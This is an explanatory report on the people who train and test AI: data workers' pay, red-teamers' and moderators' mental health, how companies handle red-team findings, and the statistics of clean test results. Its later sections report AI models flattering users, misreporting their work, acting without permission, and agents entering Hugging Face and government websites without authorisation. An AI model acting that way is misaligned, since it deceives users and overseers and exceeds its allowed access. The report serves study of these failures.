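A better-paid market has grown alongside this one since 2023. Models can learn programming by trial and error because software can check whether code runs, but no program can check in the same way whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. Developers therefore pay professionals to write sample answers and detailed marking criteria, according to the translated investigation that 凤凰网 published. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been clients of Mercor, which says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

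Advertised rates are high. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) describes platforms recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 and above. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives the $400 rate for attorneys. These figures don't show annual earnings, which depend on how many hours people get.

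| Workers | What the figure describes | Approximate hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama, Kenya | Minimum salary | $1.38 | Fairwork |
| Appen, Philippines | Fixed salary with allowances | $1.60 | Fairwork |
| Tinkogroup, mainly Ukraine | Average earnings | $2.23 to $2.98 | Fairwork |
| Data workers, United States | Median in survey | $15 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Copywriters, Mercor | Advertised starting rate | $45 | 凤凰网 |
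| Attorneys | Advertised rate | $400 | PYMNTS |

The hourly figures for Sama and Appen assume a 40-hour week, and the range for Tinkogroup reflects its usual week of 30 to 40 hours. The table doesn't adjust for living costs, which are far lower in Nairobi than in New York, but Fairwork's living wage findings suggest that lower local prices don't make up for the low pay.

Higher rates have not brought steady work. Katya had lost her work in content marketing to AI and took the Mercor job because she needed money for a flat. She liked it and thought the pay was good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Its next offer came on a Sunday evening, and the introductory meeting began 45 minutes after she signed. She worked until she had to sleep because she feared this project would disappear too. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that Mercor has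 also ended thousands of contracts to restart the work at much lower rates.

Unpaid hours lower effective pay for professionals as they do for anyone else, but professionals start from higher rates. Someone on $45 an hour would have to work two unpaid hours for every paid one before her effective pay fell to $15. For a worker on Sama's minimum, one unpaid hour for every four paid cuts hourly pay from $1.38 to $1.10, and she has far less to spare. A professional with savings or another job can also leave a bad project more easily, although Katya had neither. On-site workers are supervised more closely than most home workers. One man at Sama told Fairwork that managers controlled even his visits to the toilet.

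The tiers only partly follow education. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 people on European data work platforms. Many were highly educated but struggled to get ordinary jobs because they were migrants or cared for relatives. In the American survey, a worker with a doctorate said her employer had recruited experts in biology and then given them the same tasks as everyone else. A degree seems to bring the higher rate only when a client is paying for expertise in that subject.

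Workers in both tiers worry about helping to automate jobs. More than half of the American respondents believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36% thought it would take their own jobs. Katya, one of the professionals, said she had lost her job to ChatGPT and that Mercor was now inviting her to train a model to do the same job in the worst way imaginable.

### The vendors' case

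Vendors dispute parts of this account. Silva sought comment from five large technology companies and two vendors. Appen said it had introduced new rates so that all its contributors earn at least the equivalent of their local minimum wage. Scale AI said that Remotasks contributors choose when and how much they work, that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum, and that Fairwork's evaluation was "overly subjective in key areas". Amazon pointed to its supply chain standards, which require suppliers to treat workers with dignity and respect. Silva quotes no reply from Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia.

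There is also evidence that some of these jobs pay more than the local minimum wage. Average earnings at Tinkogroup are about twice Ukraine's monthly minimum wage, and Appen's basic daily wage in the Philippines is 15% above the regional minimum. Fairwork found that Sama pays reliably and on time, which matters where many young people can't find work. The Kenyan government's AI strategy relies on such jobs to reduce youth unemployment.

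Someone may therefore have good reason both to take the job and to object to its terms. The legal minimum is also a low standard. None of these studies examined what the same people could earn in other local jobs, so the claim that data work is better than the alternatives remains largely untested. One parent at Appen's site said he needed a second job to cover the bills.

Workers say that flexibility is a real benefit. In the American survey, 34% reported a disability, and several interviewees said that illness or caring duties ruled out a conventional workplace. One had left a campus job after catching COVID three times. Many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. But even workers who can choose their hours depend on when tasks arrive. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said that she and others used to leave their computers on overnight and start at three in the morning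 when a well-paid job appeared.

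## How does the work affect mental health?

Disturbing material can harm anyone who has to look at it for work, including content moderators, data labelers and red-teamers. Red-teamers may face a second hazard because they also help produce it. Researchers have found high rates of distress among content moderators. The evidence on red-teamers is mostly interviews, one small quantitative study and comparisons with other jobs, so nobody yet knows how many of them the work harms.

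### Seeing harmful material and producing it

Exposure alone can contribute to illness. According to *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a study of content moderators, the standard American diagnostic manual recognizes repeated or extreme exposure to the details of traumatic events as a possible cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Pictures and videos count only if someone sees them for work. A moderator who reviews footage of real assaults could fit this description. It is less clear whether it covers AI-generated images of assaults that never happened, although these may be just as hard to forget.

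Producing harmful material is more demanding than viewing it. Gillespie and colleagues describe how a red-teamer may take on the persona of a harasser, trafficker or terrorist, invent a plan such a person might use, and judge how harmful the model's answer is. She may first have to study how these people talk, and after finishing one attack she starts again with another.

A moderator might read a threatening message that someone else wrote to an ex-partner and decide whether to remove it. A red-teamer does her job well when she gets a model to write a message like that, which requires her to think like the stalker, find a pretext that gets past the model's refusal, and judge whether the result would frighten anyone.

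Red-teaming can lead to moral injury, which is distress from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's own moral code. A red-teamer may feel guilty about a harmful message she got a model to write, even though nobody received it and the exercise made the model safer. Moderators can also suffer moral injury, for instance when they see abuse they can't stop. Moral injury calls for different protection than exposure to disturbing material does. Blurring an image reduces exposure, but it doesn't help someone who is ashamed of the prompt she wrote.

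### The AURA study

Much of what researchers know about red-teamers' experience comes from *AURA* (2024), by Zhang, Amores and colleagues at the University of Minnesota and Microsoft Research. Between June and August 2023 they surveyed 67 content workers and interviewed 22. They then held workshops with 14 people to check their findings and recommendations. Of the survey respondents, 51 moderated content, 36 labelled data and nine red-teamed AI systems. Some did more than one of these jobs, and only four people solely red-teamed.

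On average, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and said that nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours a week with harmful material slept worse (a correlation of 0.36). The link was somewhat stronger for hours without a break (0.43), which statistically accounted for about 18% of the variation in sleep quality. Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such material, while 61% of all respondents spent 30 to 40 hours.

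Some people were much worse off than these averages suggest. One described the work as "scarring [their] brain for money". Another could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts that involved violence or danger to children, and two felt guilty outside working hours about past decisions.

The interviews also suggest that playing the attacker can harm workers. One worker had to "dive into white supremacist blogs", learn how people there used language and bring it back to the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better someone was at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves for what they had made the model produce. This pattern comes from what people told the researchers, who did not measure moral injury on a scale and so cannot say how common it is.

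Workshop participants strongly agreed that content work causes psychological and physical symptoms, but they considered moral injury among the least accurate findings. Only one participant listed AI testing among their roles, so that judgment mainly reflects the views of people who review material rather than testers who try to make AI produce it.

All but one of the survey respondents worked full time, as employees or contractors, and the researchers recruited many of them through technology companies and vendors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may over-represent people who coped well enough to stay. They also warn against applying the results to volunteers and crowdworkers.

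### What red-teamers may have in common with actors and soldiers

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call red-teaming "interactional labour", meaning the repeated work of playing a malicious person in conversation with a model, anticipating the harm that could follow and documenting what the model produces. They compare red-teamers with people in older professions: actors, who play harmful characters; therapists, who think constantly about harm; conflict photographers, who document it; and content moderators, who review it repeatedly.

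Pendse and colleagues argue that taking part in harm can affect mental health beyond the effect of seeing it. They first cite research on American veterans, which found that those who had killed in war showed more symptoms of PTSD than others, even after researchers accounted for their exposure to violence. Red-teamers don't hurt real people, so Pendse and colleagues also cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman when she answered questions wrongly. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. These signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text, the condition most like attacking a chatbot.

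Playing a role can affect actors after work. Some who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to notice similar symptoms in themselves, and others had nightmares about their characters' traumas. Theatre schools therefore teach "de-roling", a routine for leaving a character behind, and debriefing, in which performers discuss how a role felt. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers use a separate user profile or chat application for attacks, and think of the malicious user they play as a different person who works alongside them.

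The other professions suggest further safeguards. Managers could vary red-teamers' projects, as some social work organisations vary caseloads. Red-teamers could learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more or sleeping badly, as conflict photographers do. Companies could pay former moderators to provide peer support, and could tell red-teamers which safety features resulted from their work.

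All this is an argument by analogy. It gives good reasons to expect harm but doesn't measure how many red-teamers are harmed. The analogies are also uneven. Killing someone is very different from typing a prompt, stress during an experiment is not lasting illness, and individual actors' stories can't show how often playing a role causes problems.

There is also less direct evidence than the number of papers suggests. Pendse and colleagues rely on the AURA study for evidence of moral injury among red-teamers, as do Gillespie and colleagues, and one researcher, Jina Suh, co-wrote all three papers. Pendse and colleagues write that red-teamers report nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of PTSD. The AURA survey asked about several such symptoms, but it did not diagnose anyone or separate red-teamers' results from those of other content workers. The other main source is a *Boston Globe*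 article by two people who had red-teamed AI systems and found that the work took "a deep emotional toll". However, Pendse and colleagues note that the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study felt positive about the task.

### The first measurements of red-teamers

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) comes closest to measuring how red-teaming affects people. Twenty participants had 45 minutes each to draw out a model's biases about their own identities. The task increased their distress, made them more conscious of stigma and made them think less of the groups they belonged to. Success at the task was associated with negative psychological effects, much as the AURA interviews had suggested. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five people whose reactions worried them.

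Five out of 20 is 25%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. These participants may also differ from working red-teamers. They looked for insults to people like themselves, which may be especially upsetting, but they did so for less than an hour. Fourteen of them wanted more time and were disappointed to stop, but organisers shouldn't take enthusiasm as proof that a session is harmless.

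The result complicates the case for diverse red teams. Someone who belongs to a group may recognise abuse of that group that others miss, but may also be harmed more by seeing it. One red-teamer in the AURA study wanted a varied team but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself could have a long-term effect. *Organization Matters* (2025) also covers red-teamers' emotional reactions, but its 17 interviews can't establish how common those reactions are.

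### Rates among content moderators

There is more data on moderators, but not much. According to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025), only a few recent studies have tried to measure or improve reviewers' well-being, and researchers don't agree on what to measure.

Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors with workers in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also studied 45 people around Seattle, of whom 19 were moderators and 26 labelled data or did technical support. Everyone completed questionnaires, including the PDS-5 for PTSD and the PHQ-9 for depression. A score above a set threshold suggests that someone probably has the condition. In Seattle, trained interviewers also made diagnoses.

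| Group | Probable PTSD (questionnaire) | PTSD (interview) | Probable depression (questionnaire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| International moderators (166) | 25.9% | No interviews | 48.5% |
| US moderators (19) | 26.3% | 5.3% | 42.1% |
| US data labellers and support workers (26) | 15.4% | 0% | 30.8% |

Among the American moderators, the questionnaire identified five probable cases of PTSD, but interviewers confirmed only one. A headline rate of 26% therefore shows how many people report serious symptoms and probably overstates how many a clinician would diagnose.

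Interviewers found worse symptoms among moderators than in the comparison group of labellers and support workers. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, while nobody in the comparison group did. Gauthier and colleagues express this as about eight times the risk, but that estimate rests on only three cases. Three months later, the groups no longer differed in mood disorders. Hazardous drinking, however, was more common in the comparison group, at 38.5% against 10.5% among moderators.

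The comparison group's figures are weak evidence about the most exposed data workers, because the group's members did not expect to see disturbing material and some answered customers' questions instead of labelling data. People who label descriptions of sexual violence for a safety filter, as Sama's workers did for OpenAI, may be more like moderators, but neither column of figures includes them.

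*Beyond Content Exposure* (2026), by Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, reports the highest distress. It surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, most of whom had worked on Meta's or TikTok's platforms. Respondents averaged 21.9 on CORE-10, a set of ten questions about psychological distress over the past week, compared with about 9.9 in the general population, and 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress. On a second questionnaire, 52% scored in the range for probable depression.

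Abdelkadir and colleagues compare their average with the 10.7 reported in a survey of moderators elsewhere, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, by Spence and DeMarco (2025). Part of the gap may come from who took part. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 people working for a single company, whose staff passed on the survey link. The African researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, and 62% of their respondents had left the job. But the African respondents still moderating for TikTok averaged 17.2, which is also well above 10.7.

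Former TikTok moderators averaged 21.1, nearly four points worse than current ones. The work may do lasting damage, as several interviewees believed, but the people in most distress may also have been the most likely to leave. Losing an income matters too. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points better than those who hadn't, after the researchers allowed for other factors.

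In the African survey, workers who were exposed to disturbing material more often were more distressed. Distress scores were about 0.9 points higher for each step up a seven-level frequency scale, a difference of 5.4 points between the bottom and the top. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear effect of daily hours, but most of their participants spent four hours or less a day on disturbing material, which left little variation to study. They did find that participants in poor workplace cultures had worse depression. Interviewees in Africa described expired work permits, low pay and constant monitoring as well as the videos. One man without a valid permit was afraid whenever he saw a police officer.

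None of these studies measured people before they took the job, so they can't show how much of the distress the work caused. Their rates also can't be used as estimates for red-teamers, who often spend fewer hours on the material but take a more active part in creating it.

### Do the safeguards work?

Few safeguards have been properly tested. One exception is the advice for journalists, which Pendse and colleagues pass on to red-teamers, to imagine bulletproof glass between yourself and the screen. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) tested it in *No evidence of protection*, using 202 Mechanical Turk workers in a simulation of content moderation. It made no measurable difference to intrusive thoughts, anxiety or mood, and they concluded that nobody should recommend it to moderators. A simulation can't reproduce months of the job, but the result is a reason to test techniques from other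 professions before adopting them.

Content warnings are easy to provide, and AURA respondents rated automatic ones 3.9 out of 5 for usefulness. That rating doesn't show whether the warnings protect people. A 2022 study by Bridgland and colleagues, cited by McDonough and colleagues, found that thinking of a trigger warning did not prompt people to prepare for traumatic material. A warning can still help someone decide whether to take a job if it arrives in time. Some African moderators had answered adverts for "customer service" or "translation" and learned what the work was only in training, after moving to another country.

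Opt-outs address both hazards, since a red-teamer can refuse to play a role as well as to view an image. None of the studies described here compares people who can refuse with people who can't. Opt-outs are also less useful to contractors, because those paid by the task lose money when they skip one, and many moderators cannot skip items at all. Volunteers can quit, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that the organisers decide what other protections they get.

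The links between exposure, sleep and distress indirectly support rotation and limits on hours, though none of these studies assigned workers to different schedules. An employer can cap hours for its own staff, but a freelancer may do disturbing tasks for several vendors in one day without any of them knowing the total.

De-roling is the safeguard that most directly addresses the effects of playing the attacker, but Pendse and colleagues report no trial of it among red-teamers. Some AURA participants used a simpler form of distance by working from prepared lists of prompts, and one found it reassuring not to have come up with them. This may ease guilt, but it also loses some of the inventiveness that makes human red-teaming useful. De-roling takes time after a session, and a contractor paid only for successful attacks would have to do it unpaid. Pendse and colleagues suggest that a body like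 an actors' union could negotiate a minimum time for it.

Peer support has the best evidence, though it is only correlational. *Content moderator coping strategies*, a survey of moderators, found that those who sought support from colleagues had less distress and secondary trauma. Gauthier and colleagues found that international moderators who had told fewer people about their job had worse symptoms of PTSD and depression. Talking may help, or people who feel worse may withdraw. If talking does help, non-disclosure agreements could be removing a protection without any loss to the company that writes them. Home-based crowdworkers may have no colleagues to talk to.

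### Why low use of counselling doesn't show low need

Organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event had therapists on call. Nobody used them, which the organisers took as a sign of safety. Gillespie and colleagues reject this inference. Whether people use a therapist depends on need, but also on whether they can get an appointment, trust the therapist and expect to feel better afterwards.

Sometimes there aren't enough therapy appointments. One moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that her shift had more than 200 workers and at most two therapists, who could each see 21 people a day. At that rate, no more than about a fifth of the shift could see a therapist on a given day.

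Distrust was a bigger obstacle. The moderators interviewed in Africa all said poor confidentiality was a main reason they avoided counselling sessions, and some said their managers had learned what they disclosed in private. Others doubted the counsellors' skill. One therapist asked a moderator to go back over a distressing image in detail, which made her imagine it again. Many couldn't afford a therapist outside the company. After a South African moderator went home, the only support her former employer offered was a Kenyan phone number, which she had no credit to call.

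Every respondent to the AURA survey had access to professional support, but only 72% had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. One interviewee didn't go because they didn't feel affected enough. Another said the well-being sessions were "not for vendors", which suggests some of the people most exposed to job loss were never invited.

High use of counselling can also mislead, because attendance may not be voluntary. A former TikTok moderator said that managers forced people to attend because it was part of the process. The surveys don't settle whether counselling works. *Content moderator coping strategies* found no link between well-being services and lower distress, but the people who seek help are often those who feel worst, which could hide a benefit. Among the moderators Spence and DeMarco surveyed, 60.6% said their company's service made them feel valued or heard.

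A better way to estimate need is to give everyone an anonymous questionnaire, whether or not they have asked for help. Spence and DeMarco came close, with about 80% of one company's moderators completing their anonymous survey. Abdelkadir and colleagues found serious distress in more than half of their respondents, but these were volunteers, so the figure may not match the rate for a whole workforce. It still shows that many moderators were struggling, and all 15 people interviewed considered the company programmes unhelpful. They wanted trauma specialists from outside the company, who would have no reason to report back to a manager.

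## What happens to a red team's findings inside a company?

A red-teamer can show that a model misbehaves, but someone else, usually with a launch date to meet, decides whether to fix it, restrict it or release it unchanged. Few researchers have studied how these decisions are made inside companies. For *Organization Matters*, Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li of Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with red-teamers. Several described managers who wanted the testing to find fewer problems. There is less evidence on American developers, and most of it concerns OpenAI, which has overruled its testers but has also dropped a new model because of their findings.

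### Seventeen interviews in China

Ren and colleagues found their interviewees on LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and through people they had already interviewed. Eight worked on their own tech company's products, two worked for firms that clients hire for red-teaming, and two worked on government-linked projects. The other five were university researchers. More than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. Many of the company employees tested AI built into another product, such as a shopping site, a social network or a therapy app, so the findings apply most directly to such firms.

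The interviews lasted 46 minutes on average, and the researchers read the transcripts for recurring themes. This method can show how a manager stops an inconvenient test, but not how many managers do, and it mostly captures the testers' side of each dispute.

### Testing that comes last

Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. Fixing a serious flaw at that stage can mean rebuilding the product and missing the launch, even if a meeting might have been enough to fix it during planning. The manager faces those consequences immediately, while the harm from leaving the flaw alone falls on users later and may never happen.

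One contractor felt the pressure on the fifth day of an exercise, when his boss hinted that the testers should let the blue team win, because that would avoid trouble later. (The blue team is the group that defends the system, often the engineers who built it.)

Another contractor tested weather-prediction software. His team got it to invent weather disasters and added entertaining touches, which the leaders thought might work as social media promotion. The team also found a way to pause the sensors linked to the system. Eventually the leaders, now furious, ordered a halt, and the testers switched off the monitoring features that their attacks required. The contractor said the defenders had no way to fix the flaw itself.

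Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. One consequence is that nobody can trust the record, because a report that the red team failed to break a system reads the same whether the system held up or the boss had asked the testers to fail.

Testers did better when outside rules supported them. A woman who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up said that its early results did not meet Apple's App Store requirements. That put the company under pressure, and her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

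Ren and colleagues recommend involving red-teamers from the design stage, when changes are still easy to make. The incentives they describe make this sensible, but they did not test it.

### Testing only what a regulator checks

A risk-management expert who red-teamed a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor online opinion. His job was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot repeated any of the terms. At a large social media company, four people divided a similar list to check the comments an AI system left under users' posts. One of the four said they discussed only their assigned keywords and had no broader goal.

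A list of terms that a chatbot must avoid suits a company because it makes clear exactly when the work is finished. But it is a poor guide to safety, since a chatbot can avoid every term on the list and still mislead or humiliate someone.

A woman who tested AI-generated content for an online shopping company said frankly that the company would aim to be the "second least" compliant. She explained that violations were common in the industry, so regulators were unlikely to single her company out, and that the safest product would give customers a worse experience. If a regulator punishes only the worst of ten companies, moving from tenth place to ninth avoids the penalty, but moving from ninth to first costs money and brings no further benefit from the regulator. If all ten companies reason this way, standards can fall across the industry while only one company is punished.

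Ren and colleagues call this "organizational mediocracy". They heard about it from an employee and don't report seeing a written policy. They also found a company that did more than the minimum. When people trying out its therapy app showed signs of distress, staff offered to talk to them in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. The employee who described this saw it as a duty, because these users were helping to test the system.

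### Habits that narrow the search

Some red teams overlook problems even when nobody has told them to. One university researcher said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs that follow from the training method, which is where the defenders already expect an attack.

By contrast, the expert on the government project had a manager who told his team to use their imaginations, assuming that engineers would already have fixed any working attack documented online. But nobody knows that an old attack has stopped working until somebody tries it, and published attacks are the easiest for an ordinary troublemaker to find. Even so, repeating an old attack looks less productive than finding a new one. OpenAI did reuse old attacks when it tested Astra.

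Lists of known harms have a similar weakness. Ren and colleagues found that when defenders see the list in advance, they strengthen the system against those harms. The system then passes the test but may be no safer against other harms.

Testers also had little contact with the people they were meant to protect. When asked who those people were, one tester said teenagers and another named only the customers of their company's platform. Consulting experts did not always make up for this lack of contact. The therapy app's developers consulted psychologists, whose standard questionnaires worked well in a clinic but often confused or annoyed people when an AI system sent them. The company learned this from its users and shortened the questionnaires.

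### Who gets the work

On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A junior tester who reports a fundamental flaw is telling more senior colleagues that they built the product badly, and she may need their help to fix it. The contractor whose boss wanted the defenders to win said that being outnumbered put social pressure on the testers throughout.

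Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said managers might give some guidance in meetings, but that staff had to look after their own mental health. Another felt partly to blame for the harm the work did to colleagues. All respondents to the AURA survey, by contrast, had access to professional support.

The tester from the shopping company said that women eventually did all of her red team's testing for pornographic content, although men had outnumbered women on the team when she joined. A male colleague who had resigned earlier told her that viewing AI-generated pornography had affected his sex life, and a manager said that the work could harm men's physical health. Men who objected moved to other tasks or left. Managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit. The tester also said that the room felt more normal when a woman presented such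 material than when a man did.

Only two of the 17 interviewees were women, and this account comes largely from one of them, who also made the "second least" remark. Part of it is second-hand. A male researcher gave some support to the idea that colleagues treat the arrangement as natural. He attributed it to a belief that women in Western countries, where the technology originated, are more comfortable with sexual content. If the woman's account is accurate, the managers recognised that the material was harmful and responded by changing who had to look at it. But the evidence covers one team and can't establish a pattern across Chinese companies, let alone elsewhere.

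### How much testing time do American developers allow?

Parts of the Chinese study don't apply well outside China. The lists of banned terms belong to a system of state control over online speech with no close equivalent in the United States or Europe. The tester from the shopping company also thought that leaders such as Microsoft and Baidu were in a position to take security seriously, while companies trying to catch up only wanted to avoid mistakes and keep their users. On that view, the largest American developers should do better. But they also compete with one another, and a late finding delays their launches just as it would for a company in China.

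In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test recent models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which quotes a current tester who called the change reckless. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the *Financial Times* spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources and less thorough work. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names o3 as one of the affected models and links the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. All these accounts draw on the same report, so they are one piece of evidence, though eight sources is a fair number for such a story.

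*OpenAI's Safety Gamble*, The Digital Speaker's brief summary of the newspaper's article, adds that testers of GPT-4 took two months to uncover some threats, which a one-week test would have missed. It also reports that the models OpenAI released often differed from the versions people had tested, so even a thorough finding might not describe the product on sale.

The number of days a company spends testing is only a rough measure of effort, because the company can assign more people or run more automated tests at once. The time between releases is an even rougher measure. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes OpenAI's pace that September as "breakneck", with GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month, two more models about three weeks later and another planned for October. But OpenAI could have been testing several of these models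 in parallel for much longer than the gaps between their releases.

### A warning that lost to the numbers

The clearest case of an overruled warning comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

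Before OpenAI launched the update, the model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers were in-house model designers, not adversarial red-teamers. They had not identified flattery as the problem, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI trusted the favourable results over the testers' vague doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It completed the launch on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

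People tend to enjoy being agreed with, so users asked in a trial which model they preferred were likely to reward the fault that testers had partly noticed. As with the Chinese keyword lists, a harm with no test of its own had little chance of stopping a release, because the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good.

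### Releases that findings changed

OpenAI has since given several examples of acting on what it found. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that a limited number of staff were already using. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" pointed out that this had slowed the company's own work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomed the pause but thought it a bad sign that such a step counted as good news. He also warned that patching symptoms one by one can leave the underlying problem in place.

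That August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, and there was early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

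Astra did reach that level, and OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026 after strengthening its protections against harmful hacking, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) adds that the company withheld the model's most advanced hacking abilities from the public, and that Anthropic reserved its Mythos 5.1 model for selected organisations the same week. In cases like these, a finding leads the company to limit who gets which abilities, but the launch still goes ahead.

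A finding did stop a launch later that month. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a report for *The Wall Street Journal*, says the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff calls the cancellation rare for a major developer. It is strong evidence that testers can stop a planned launch, even of a model that was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks by itself.

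It is harder to say how much the testers achieved on their own. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The two faults showed up in poor test results, so the case doesn't show whether a tester's unease would now be enough by itself, as OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode.

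On the day of the cancellation, the company also proposed a remedy for testing that comes too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Developers would then make part of the safety case earlier, when they have spent less. OpenAI calls the full version an aspiration and was still working on a framework.

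Nobody outside these companies knows how many findings they ignored. A developer has good reason to publicise a launch it stopped but little reason to mention a warning it dismissed, unless the consequences become as obvious as they did with GPT-4o. None of these cases involves a European developer.

OpenAI published the system card for its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after the cancellation. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Tests had shown that the model resisted jailbreaks less well, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses. But OpenAI released the model even though it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1. The new model may have had a milder form of the fault, or OpenAI may have become more willing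 to accept it. An outsider would need comparable results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra to tell which.

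## Do safety evaluations make developers answerable to outsiders?

Safety evaluations tell outsiders things about AI models that they couldn't otherwise learn, but they rarely make a developer answerable to anyone outside the company. That depends on who does the testing and on what terms. Against Bovens's four tests, the main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Does the developer owe information? | Can outsiders ask questions? | Can they pass judgement? | Can consequences follow? |
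|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests its own model | Only where a law requires it to publish | Not as a right | Yes, but only on what it publishes | Mostly bad publicity |
| The developer invites an evaluator | Only what it has agreed to provide | Yes, within the agreed scope | Yes, but the developer may control what appears | Mostly bad publicity |
| An agreement requires an auditor | Yes, if the agreement covers access | Yes, within the agreement | Yes, often in private | Only if the board or the public acts |
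| A law requires an auditor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a regulator enforces it |

### What a clean test result can prove

A single successful attack proves that a model can fail, but proving that it won't fail is much harder because the next attack could still succeed.

Under the right conditions, though, a run of unsuccessful attacks does put a ceiling on the failure rate. Suppose a model fails on any given request with probability *p*, and a tester tries *n* requests, drawn independently and at random from the kind of use that matters. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% ceiling is the value of *p* at which a spotless result would turn up only 5% of the time:

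(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If users sent the model ten million such requests a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures daily. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

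Red-teaming meets neither condition. The attempts aren't independent, because one person tends to try variations on a few ideas, and a small group may write most of the attacks, as in Anthropic's 2022 study. Survey statisticians' standard correction for this kind of clustering is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different people) to 1 (identical). If 50 people make 20 attempts each and ρ is 0.2, their 1,000 attempts count as about 208 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 0.3% to 1.4%. If no attack succeeds, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results and has to guess it.

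Red-team prompts aren't a random sample either, because testers choose prompts they expect to work. A model may fail far more often in testing than in ordinary use, but less often than it would against a determined attacker who knows a trick the red team never tried. The 3/n ceiling therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use or to such an attacker. Attackers can also keep trying: if every attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, someone who made 231 attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

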